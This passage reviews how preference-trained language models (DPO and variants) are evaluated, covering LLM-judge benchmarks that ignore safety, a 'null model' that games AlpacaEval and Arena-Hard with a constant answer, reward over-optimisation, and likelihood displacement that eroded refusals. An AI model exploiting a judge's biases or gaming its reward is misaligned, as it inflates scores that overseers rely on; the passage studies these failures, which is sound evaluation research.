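Arena-Hard's basic score does not control for length. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to give more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. They also offer a score adjusted for length and for formatting such as headers and lists, and the request for detail lowered that score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8.

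### How many prompts raise a safety issue

The way the developers chose the prompts suggests that only a small share concern safety, though finding the exact share would require labeling every prompt. MT-Bench is the clearest case, since none of its eight categories concerns safety. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues write that their paper "largely neglects safety", although they expect that a different judging prompt could measure honesty and harmlessness.

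Arena-Hard's developers removed offensive content from the final set, and none of the seven qualities they used to choose prompts favours those that test a model's caution. A technical question can still happen to raise a safety issue, for instance if it asks for code that breaks into a computer.

AlpacaEval 2 takes its instructions from five older test sets. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) counts 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness test set and 80 from Vicuna. Anthropic's collection of harmful prompts is not among the five. Some of these sets may still contain risky requests, since Koala's questions come from real users.

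A few such requests would hardly affect the score. Suppose that 16 of the 805 instructions, or 2%, asked for something dangerous. If a model went from winning half of those 16 comparisons to losing all of them, its overall win rate would fall by about one point. A new loss that gained 3.5 points over DPO on the other instructions, as LSC-DPO did on the whole set, would still score well above DPO.

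The judge may not penalize a dangerous answer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the task that AlpacaEval 2 gives its judge, which is to choose the better output by its "quality and relevance". The task doesn't mention harm or refusal.

Tatsu Lab states in its software documentation, *alpaca eval*, that the AlpacaEval benchmark "does not measure the risks that a model could cause". On the official results page, *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, it invites other researchers to contribute test sets for safety.

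### Reward models as judges

Researchers can also use a reward model as the judge. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of automatic judges, describes the procedure: the reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred. Researchers can then report a win rate, which is how often their model's answer scores higher, or compare the two models' average scores.

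Win rate and average reward can favour different models. Suppose model A's answers to three prompts receive rewards of 2, 1.5 and −4, while model B's all receive 1. Model A wins on two of the three prompts, but its average is about −0.2, against model B's 1. If the −4 was for a dangerous answer, the win rate would count it as a single loss however bad it was, while the average would reflect its severity, provided the reward model gives dangerous answers low scores.

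A model's average reward is meaningful only when compared with another model's average on the same prompts. A reward model's predictions depend only on differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary and may differ from one prompt to the next. These arbitrary amounts cancel out when two models answer the same prompts. They don't cancel out across different prompts, so an average reward of 3 on one set and 2 on another doesn't show that a model did better on the first set.

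Reward-model scores are circular when the same reward model also labelled the training pairs, because they then measure how well the trained model learned the reward model's preferences, including any mistaken ones. The ranking model PairRM labelled the pairs for SimPO's "Instruct" condition, but Meng and colleagues used other judges for their main results.

Suppose that a reward model gives an extra point to answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. If it labels the training pairs, the chosen answers will tend to be the more confident ones, and the trained model will learn to sound confident. When the same reward model scores the trained model's answers, it adds the extra point again, so the score rises even if the answers are no more accurate than before. Similarly, if a reward model penalizes refusals, the score could rise as the trained model refuses fewer dangerous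 requests.

Using a different reward model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two reward models trained on the same human labels, or built from the same language model, may well make the same mistakes. LLM judges can have this problem too. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2, so the standard experiment trains and tests on the preferences of closely related models. A useful check is to have people, or a less closely related LLM, compare the same answers. If most of the gain disappears, the model has probably learned one judge's preferences.

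### A constant answer with a top score

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested whether a model could score well without answering the questions. Their "null model" returned the same text whatever the prompt. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, where the best real model scored 82.6, and 9.55 on MT-Bench's first-turn questions, where the best real model scored 8.96.

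A high score therefore does not prove that a model gives useful answers, since any person reading these constant answers would have rejected them. However, the constant answer was a deliberate attack, and when Zheng, Pang and colleagues tried constant answers that consisted only of self-praise, the judge gave them win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval 2. Their result is no reason to think that SimPO or KTO got its scores by fooling the judge in this way.

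The experiment is better evidence of the limits of correcting a judge for one known bias. Length control raised the cheating model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because its answer was short. Preference training could also accidentally teach a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses if the training labels reward the same things, but the experiment did not test this.

### The same models under a newer judge

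A more practical concern is that OpenAI has retired gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that the SimPO paper used as its judge on Arena-Hard. Qu and colleagues therefore used a newer judge, gpt-4.1, when they re-evaluated SimPO's released Llama-3-8B models from the "Base" condition. They tested the models on both the original Arena-Hard prompts and the hard prompts from version 2.0, where the baseline is o3-mini, a later OpenAI model.

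| Model | Original Arena-Hard, judged by gpt-4.1 (%) | Arena-Hard 2.0, judged by gpt-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| SimPO | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| IPO | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 10.3 | 0.7 |

Every preference-trained model scored below the SFT model it started from, by more than the reported error ranges. This was also true of three methods missing from the table, the best of which, CPO, reached 22.4% and 7.4%. With the original judge, Meng and colleagues had found that every method beat SFT on Arena-Hard.

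Qu and colleagues conclude only that scores from the new judge may not be comparable with the old ones. The new judge may favor different kinds of answers. It may also be better at spotting mistakes in technical answers, which would fit the lower mathematics scores that Meng and colleagues reported for most methods. Or the two groups may have run the test differently. Having people compare a sample of the SFT and DPO answers would help decide between these explanations.

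Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results because they could not reproduce the original procedure, and relied on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. AlpacaEval 2 has the same problem, since its standard judge in 2024 was also gpt-4-1106-preview. Researchers who can no longer use that model have to choose another judge, and their win rates may not be comparable with those in earlier papers. A change of judge could explain some of the differences between the SimPO and LSC-DPO papers' results for the same methods.

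## Whether a preference score can stand in for safety

Authors who report only win rates sometimes suggest that their method also makes models less harmful. They rarely spell out the reasoning, but it has to run roughly as follows:

1. LLM judges prefer the answers that people would prefer.
2. People take safety into account when they choose between answers.
3. The test prompts include enough risky requests for safety to affect the result.
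4. A model with a higher preference score is therefore probably safer.

There is fair evidence that judges agree with people, and some evidence that people prefer safer answers. The claim about the prompts is mostly false for the benchmarks in papers on DPO variants.

### A proof in favour of win rates

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make the best theoretical case for win rates. They prove that the only way to score a model using preference data alone is with a win rate or a close variant of one.

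Zhang and Ranganath consider a set of prompts, a tested model, a baseline model and a rater. For a prompt $x$, the rater prefers the tested model's answer $y$ to the baseline's answer $y_0$ with probability $P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$. They require any score to meet two conditions. If there is only one possible prompt and one possible answer from each model, the score must depend only on this probability and must rise with it. Otherwise a model could score well with answers that the rater dislikes.

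The score must also average cases by how often they occur. If a model gives a clear answer 90% of the time and a rambling one 10% of the time, its score must be 0.9 times the clear answer's score plus 0.1 times the rambling answer's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of baseline answers. Only one family of formulas meets both conditions:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

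Here $h$ can be any strictly increasing function, and $h(p)=p$ gives the ordinary win rate. The idea is that a model's behaviour is a mixture of single answers to single prompts, so the averaging rule makes the score an average over these cases. The other condition then requires each case's score to be $h$ of the rater's probability.

This gives authors a good reason to prefer win rates to some other common measures. The share of stored preference pairs that a model ranks correctly fails the test, because the model may hardly ever write either answer. DPO's loss also fails, because likelihood displacement can lower the win rate even as the loss improves. Zhang and Ranganath extend this criticism to IPO and other methods that train directly on stored preferences.

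The proof covers only evaluations that use nothing except preference data. A safety test uses other information, such as the fact that a certain dose of a drug is lethal, so the proof doesn't show that a win rate measures safety.

Choosing a different $h$ can't fill this gap, because the only input to $h$ is the rater's preference. If the rater likes a lethal answer exactly as much as a refusal, every choice of $h$ gives the two the same score. A different $h$ can, however, make strongly disliked answers count for more. Suppose the rater prefers model A's answer with probability 0.6 on 98 prompts and 0.01 on two others, while model B's probability is 0.56 on all 100. Model A has the higher win rate, 58.8% against 56%, but with $h(p)=\log p$ model B scores higher, at −0.580 against −0.593.

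The proof also holds for any prompts and any rater. It therefore covers a win rate on 500 requests for computer code, which gives no information about requests for poison. The rater on AlpacaEval 2 is GPT-4 Turbo, so the proof doesn't show whether the result reflects what people prefer. Zhang and Ranganath avoided that problem in their experiments by training a judge model and using it both to relabel their data and to score the results.

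Researchers already break the proof's conditions when they have a good reason. For example, length control can give different scores to two answers with the same chance of winning. Researchers could just as reasonably count a dangerous answer against a model even if the judge rates it highly.

### How closely judges track people

Feuer and colleagues compared the results of eight leading models on four benchmarks. Chatbot Arena collects users' votes, Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, and HELM and LiveBench use questions with known answers.

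| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The correlation of 0.81 suggests that LLM judges and people broadly agree about which models are better, and the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench developers reported similar agreement. Arena-Hard scores correlate less closely with the tests with known answers than the users' votes do.

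Both correlations are rough estimates because they come from only eight models. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81, and from about −0.42 to 0.86 for the one of 0.40. The lower figure is not a correlation with safety either. LiveBench covers coding, mathematics, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following, and its close agreement with HELM suggests that both mainly measure general ability.

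In the abstract, Feuer and colleagues make the bolder claim that the preferences of LLM judges "do not correlate with concrete measures of safety". They kept this wording in the final version, published at ICLR in 2025, although they softened an earlier claim about the importance of SFT. Their SFT experiments give the claim about judges some support, because larger training sets tended to raise safety scores but Arena-Hard scores didn't follow the same pattern.

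Six models, three before DPO and three after, were tested on both Arena-Hard and a collection of safety benchmarks, which allows a more direct check. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.18. With so few models, the true relationship could still be fairly strong in either direction, so these results don't establish whether the scores are correlated.

### What changes a judge's verdict

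In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues made the same change to every Arena-Hard answer from their top-scoring model, a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then judged the altered answers.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Rude and sarcastic tone | 96% |

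These are percentages of the original score. A model that originally scored 40 would score about 35 if every answer contained a factual error, and less than 2 if its tone were sarcastic.

The sarcastic answers were changed more than the ones with errors. The researchers introduced each error by hand and left the rest of the answer alone, whereas GPT-4o-mini was told to annoy the reader and rewrote whole answers to make them sarcastic. In the example they print, the error affects one bullet point in a long plan for building a chatbot. Many people would also choose that plan over one that was sarcastic throughout. Feuer and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the altered answers, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o-mini penalizes errors less than people do.

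Not every attempt to make an answer look better raises its score. When Feuer and colleagues added real references to a model's answers to make them seem more authoritative, the score fell by almost half. The judge often called the references unnecessary.

The small penalty for errors still matters for safety, because a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can kill someone, and a model could easily make up a 13% loss by writing in a style that the judge prefers. But none of the alterations was meant to make an answer dangerous, so the experiment does not directly estimate how much a harmful answer would lower the score.

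### Near-equal safety ratings

Feuer and colleagues had judges rate pairs of Arena-Hard answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across models, the style ratings matched the overall scores almost perfectly. Most models had nearly the same safety rating, although they ranged from one with only 125 million parameters to several of OpenAI's GPT models. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style ahead of safety.

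The safety ratings could also be nearly equal because of the prompts and the judge's instructions, whatever weight the judge gives to safety. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, both answers will usually be harmless, and a judge should rate them equally safe. The judge was instructed to choose a tie when in doubt.

A statistical analysis of 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o is consistent with this explanation. Feuer and colleagues looked for a few underlying factors that could account for all five ratings, and found three that explained more than 99% of the variation in correctness and 87% of the variation in style, but only 4% of the variation in safety. They find this troubling because it suggests that safety is almost independent of the other qualities. But the result would be the same if the safety rating were nearly always a tie and changed only on an occasional risky prompt.

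The revised paper also gives average results for a panel of four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The correlation between a model's safety rating and its overall score was 0.73, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This suggests that judges reward safety, but a correlation ignores the size of the differences. It can be high when better models' safety ratings are consistently higher by a tiny amount, even if safety contributes almost nothing to the overall score. The judges also gave all their ratings in the same reply as the verdict, so a generally good answer may have received higher ratings on everything.

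These results could therefore reflect the judges' priorities, the content of the prompts, or both. To separate the two, researchers would have to collect the same ratings on requests for dangerous help. Judges in the papers on DPO variants have even less reason to consider safety, because Arena-Hard's standard instructions cover mistakes, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity and missing information, but not safety.

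### Whether people choose the safer answer

Doctors should be better than most people at recognising dangerous medical advice, so their choices are a favourable test of whether people consider safety when choosing between answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries picked the answers they preferred without knowing which model wrote each one. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 counted as a clinically meaningful failure.

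The study concludes that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. Part of the evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons with detailed ratings of both answers. Depending on the criterion, between 39% and 46% of the choices carried no positive safety signal, meaning that the clinician had rated the chosen answer no higher than the rejected one. Elhassan and colleagues also report how often the chosen answer had the lower rating, which makes it possible to separate ties from contradictions:

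| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Tie | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Most of the choices without a positive signal were ties. If two answers are equally harmless, a clinician can prefer the clearer one without neglecting safety. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time, and when the accuracy ratings differed, they chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. These results support the claim that people prefer safer answers, and the support is much stronger than the paper's title suggests.

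These results probably also overstate somewhat how closely the clinicians' preferences tracked harmlessness. The same person chose the answer and rated it, and someone who has decided that an answer is better may rate it more highly on every criterion. Having different people choose and rate the answers would be a cleaner test. Being asked to rate harmlessness may also have made the clinicians pay more attention to it than an ordinary user would when voting in Chatbot Arena.

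Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, scored 0.588. Whether an answer refused or told the user to seek urgent care scored almost zero. All the features together scored 0.731.

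The study concludes from this that surface features outweigh safety, but the gap is small. Completeness, which it counts as a surface feature, also affects safety in medicine, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is dangerous. The two groups of features overlap heavily, because their separate scores add up to far more than 0.731. Adding the safety ratings to the surface features still raises the score by about 0.14, so clinicians seem to have given safety some weight of its own.

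### Why the model rankings are hard to read

In the same study, preference and safety appear to conflict at the level of whole models. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, had the highest harmlessness failure rate, at 18.0%. The next most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 7.2%.

A chart in the paper shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. Its meaning depends on how Elhassan and colleagues coded preference. If a higher number means a more popular model, popular models failed less often, which contradicts the paper's argument. If they used ranks, with 1 for the most popular model, popular models failed more often.

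The scores in the paper's main table support neither reading. The correlation between preference scores and failure rates across its 12 models is about −0.06, but with so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. Another table gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones, even though no model in the main table exceeds 18%. The two tables must use different sets of ratings, or one of them contains an error.

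A corrected correlation would still be hard to interpret because the models were tested on different cases. Specialists picked models relevant to their own work, and models that could read images were more likely to get electrocardiograms. Clinicians found that 90% of the answers about electrocardiograms failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% of those about endocrinology. A model can therefore have a high failure rate because it was given harder cases.

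This problem affects preference votes less, because each vote compares two answers to the same case. The clinicians' individual choices are therefore better evidence than the model rankings, and those choices mostly favour the safer answer.

Longer answers may weaken the link between clinicians' preferences and a model's accuracy and harmlessness. Among shorter answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Among longer answers, the correlation was 0.01. For harmlessness, the correlations were 0.25 among shorter answers and −0.14 among longer ones. Differences in the models and cases may also explain these results, but they are consistent with the worry that people can prefer a long answer because it seems thorough.

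### What the prompts leave out

The three main benchmarks probably contain few prompts on which models can differ in safety, so even a judge with perfect priorities would find few such differences. Feuer and colleagues sorted Arena-Hard's 250 topics into 11 groups, most of them technical, such as programming, web development, machine learning and mathematics. The cybersecurity and cryptography group is the most likely to contain risky requests. No group covers medicine, weapons or self-harm, although a miscellaneous group may include a few such prompts.

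A short calculation gives a sense of how many risky prompts a benchmark would need. If $q$ is their share of the total, then

$$\text{overall change} = (1-q)\times\text{change on ordinary prompts} + q\times\text{change on risky prompts}$$

Suppose a new loss raises the win rate over DPO by 3.5 points on ordinary prompts but lowers it from 50% to zero on risky ones. The two changes cancel out when the share of risky prompts, $q$, is about 6.5%, or 53 of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts. If the win rate on risky prompts fell by 10 points instead, the changes would cancel out when $q$ is about a quarter.

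Changing the topics of a preference benchmark's questions may not be enough to make it measure safety. Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This suggests that the judge's preferences depend more on general features of a model's writing than on the subject. The new questions weren't chosen to be risky, so the result doesn't show whether risky questions would change the ranking. But a benchmark designer who added risky questions would be wise to also tell the judge how to treat dangerous answers.

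### What survives of the argument

Better prompts would repair much of the argument but leave a mathematical gap in it. Judges can agree with people, and people can prefer safer models, without judges preferring safer models. If $a$ is the correlation between judges' scores and human preference across a set of models, and $b$ is the correlation between human preference and safety, the correlation between judges' scores and safety can lie anywhere in the range

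$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = 0.81$, the figure for Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, and $b = 0.5$, the range is −0.10 to 0.91. The relationship is guaranteed to be positive only if $b$ is above 0.59. Nobody has measured $b$ for models trained with different DPO variants.

Preference votes are also relative, so the better of two answers may still be harmful, as with LSC-DPO's wins on harmful prompts. More votes make the ranking more precise but don't show how often the winner is dangerous, so developers also need failure rates.

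If the prompts are risky and the raters can recognise a dangerous answer and are asked to look for one, the answer they prefer will usually be at least as safe as the alternative. In the clinicians' comparisons, the preferred answer was at least as harmless 96% of the time. Votes collected under those conditions could help a developer choose between two models.

The standard win rates for DPO variants come from mostly harmless prompts and from judges whose instructions don't mention safety. A higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard is therefore very weak evidence that a model has become either safer or more dangerous.

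## Behaviour outside the training distribution

A preference dataset covers only a tiny share of the situations in which a model is used, and those situations can differ from the data in three ways. The prompts may be new, as when the training pairs covered adults' doses of paracetamol and a parent asks about a toddler. The answers may be new, because even on a prompt from its training data, the model can write an answer that differs from both answers in the pair. Or the setting may be new. For example, the user may write in another language, the question may come after thirty earlier messages, or the model may be operating a pharmacy's ordering software instead of chatting.

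Distribution shifts can also be divided into shifts in groups, prompts and preferences, as Jian and Yang (2026) do in *TPO*. They point out that minimizing DPO's loss on the training comparisons amounts to assuming that preferences in deployment will follow the same distribution. Their variant accounts for worse cases at each level, for example by giving more weight to the groups on which the model does worst.

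Any training method has difficulty with new prompts and settings. DPO also has a particular problem with answers missing from its training data, because its loss barely constrains their probabilities.

### What the loss leaves free

DPO's loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Other answers must then gain probability, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

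Take an invented case in which the two answers start out equally likely:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rejected answer | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| All other answers | 0.80 | 0.945 |

The chosen answer's log-ratio is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ and the rejected answer's is $\log 0.05 = -3.00$, so the gap has grown from zero to 2.30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log \sigma(0.23) \approx 0.585$, even though the chosen answer is half as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had risen to a probability of 0.60 and the rejected one had fallen to 0.06, because the chosen answer would still be ten times as likely as the rejected one.

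Suppose the prompt asks for help with a burglary and both answers in the pair are refusals. Other refusals have a total probability of 0.60 and burglary instructions 0.20, so the model refuses 80% of the time. The loss is 0.585 whether the displaced probability of 0.145 all goes to other refusals or all goes to instructions, but the refusal rate stays at 80% in the first case and falls to 65.5% in the second.

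*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and two labels that rank the first two answers in opposite orders. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A model that gives each of them half the time reaches this minimum, but so does a model that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated.

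They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant whose loss reaches zero once the gap between the two sequences is wide enough. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models trained with DPO, where the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers declined gradually during training. The paper infers that similar answers probably became less likely too, and irrelevant ones more likely. This is plausible, but the combined probability alone can't confirm it, because the lost probability could have gone to slight rewordings of the chosen answer.

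### How "No" can turn into "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if probability moves from the chosen answer to others as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, a prompt asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and the model replies with a single word. After one round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on one such prompt for 100 steps. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one stage from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

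The reversal didn't last. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average across the eight runs with steadily falling loss, but by step 25 nearly all the gains had gone to other forms of "no". The experiment shows that DPO can, at least temporarily, push a model towards the opposite of the chosen answer, even with a single training example and no conflicting labels.

The explanation lies in how a model represents words. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have related vectors. When DPO trains on a pair of one-word answers, the change in the log-probability of any third word $z$ depends on

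$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

where $W$ is a word's vector and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Suppose that the vectors have just two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1), whose inner product with "Yes" is 1. "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from it means moving towards agreement, and "Yes" benefits. Training also adjusts the vectors themselves, which pushes "No" up directly. Whether "No" gains or loses overall depends on the balance between these effects.

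For longer answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the vectors representing the model's internal state as it processes the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers as more alike, which should cause more displacement. To test this, models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the further the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. Similarity in the wording of the two answers did not predict displacement.

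*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that training on one pair also affects similar answers in other pairs, and suggests this spillover as a possible cause of displacement. It can't be the only cause, since displacement also occurs when training on a single pair.

### Refusal training that weakened refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues then tested whether displacement could make a model less safe. They used two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, the ranking model PairRM picked the better one. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85%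 of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

The training was meant to increase refusals but reduced them. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the drops on the test prompts were similar. In one example, Llama refused twice to write an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training with one refusal marked as chosen and the other as rejected, it wrote the email.

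They tried two main remedies. One was to add an SFT term to the loss. The other was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Both prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. The changes in the chosen answers' average log-probability tell a different story:

| Training method | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
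| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

With filtering, the chosen answers still became much less likely, but the models refused more often, so filtering apparently made the displacement benign. A researcher who looked only at these log-probabilities would have chosen the SFT term over filtering, even though filtering led to more refusals. Evidence that a variant keeps the chosen answer likely therefore does not show how often the model will refuse.

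The experiment shows what can happen under fairly aggressive training. For each model, the researchers used the largest of five learning rates at which the loss still fell, and a smaller one might have done less damage. Filtering also discards most of the training data. Keeping 5% leaves only about 18 pairs, and refusals started falling again when the researchers kept more than 15%. Because the experiment used only harmful prompts, a higher refusal rate doesn't show that a model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

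A developer could still run into the same problem by accident. The "Instruct" condition in the SimPO paper builds its pairs in much the same way. If the dataset includes harmful prompts that the model already refuses, many of the pairs will consist of two refusals. UltraFeedback is mainly about helpfulness, so it may contain few such pairs, but a dataset built to improve safety would contain many. The section on refusal calibration covers whether ordinary preference training also weakens refusals.

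### Variants that claim to prevent displacement

IPO's fixed target for the gap does not prevent displacement. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with IPO, the chosen answers' log-probability fell by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, more than with DPO, and refusals again declined. Their theory also extends to SimPO, but they leave open whether displacement occurs with KTO and ORPO. ORPO has a built-in SFT term, which should help, and several other variants, including CPO, add one to a DPO-style loss.

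Later work mostly changes the loss or the treatment of difficult pairs. *Rethinking DPO* proposes BDPO, a variant that kept the combined probability of the two answers high and stable throughout training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of drift, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a second level of optimisation around DPO. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. It uses ambiguous pairs as a signal for the direction of training, without applying a DPO-style loss to them directly.

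*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracks changes in probability more closely, measuring how much more likely the chosen answers become and, separately, how the probabilities of unrelated or scrambled texts change. These measurements can reveal when a model has widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers mainly by making everything less likely. Researchers could extend the method to safety by also measuring the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt.

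*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) directly challenges filtering, arguing that difficult pairs are useful if the training handles them properly. It compares its method with CHES filtering and with an added SFT-style term, using UltraFeedback and win rates. That comparison can show whether filtering discards information about answer quality, but not whether a model keeps its refusals. Razin, Malladi and colleagues think that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, so a result in favour of keeping difficult pairs on UltraFeedback would be compatible with theirs.

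The evidence that a remedy protects refusals comes mainly from the original experiment, which used two models and one set of harmful prompts. The probabilities and win rates measured for the newer losses do not show whether those losses protect refusals. *Suan* (2026) addresses this gap more directly because it aims to correct direct preference methods when developers use them for safety training.

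### Over-optimisation

Displacement concerns where probability goes within training. A related concern is how far training should go at all. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this in RLHF before DPO existed. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of human raters, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against the second. Pushed too far, optimisation against an imperfect score can lower the true one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

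$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score rises as the model moves away from its reference, peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and then falls.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that over-optimisation would occur there too. The original DPO paper listed as open questions whether this happens and whether a slight decline in one of its results was an example. To answer the question, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

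Win rates rose and then fell as the models drifted further from the reference. Under the weakest constraint on drift, models often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. Models trained with IPO deteriorated less than those trained with the other two losses, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

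The study also suggests that falling likelihoods are not always harmful, since performance first improved as the chosen answers became less likely and declined only later. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that SFT has usually already trained the reference model on the chosen answers, so almost any movement away from that model will make them less likely. They conclude that some decrease may even be necessary for improvement. This is reasonable for summaries, where many wordings are equally good, but less reassuring when the chosen answer is a refusal and an alternative gives instructions for a crime.

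The experiment used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality, so it shows when GPT-4 begins to prefer the answers less often. Refusals could deteriorate before or after that point. Someone who tunes $\beta$ by win rate will avoid the decline in win rate. Qu and colleagues had not yet reached such a decline when they tested DPO on AlpacaEval 2, since the win rate was still highest at the smallest $\beta$ they tried. A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), tries to limit over-optimisation by reweighting the training data.

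### How the implicit reward generalises

Researchers can test how well DPO's implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio, ranks pairs that were not in its training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared it with explicit reward models trained on the same data. The comparison used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on that dataset and five others. On the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, which is close to even. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by an average of 3% under these and other shifts, and by at most 7%.

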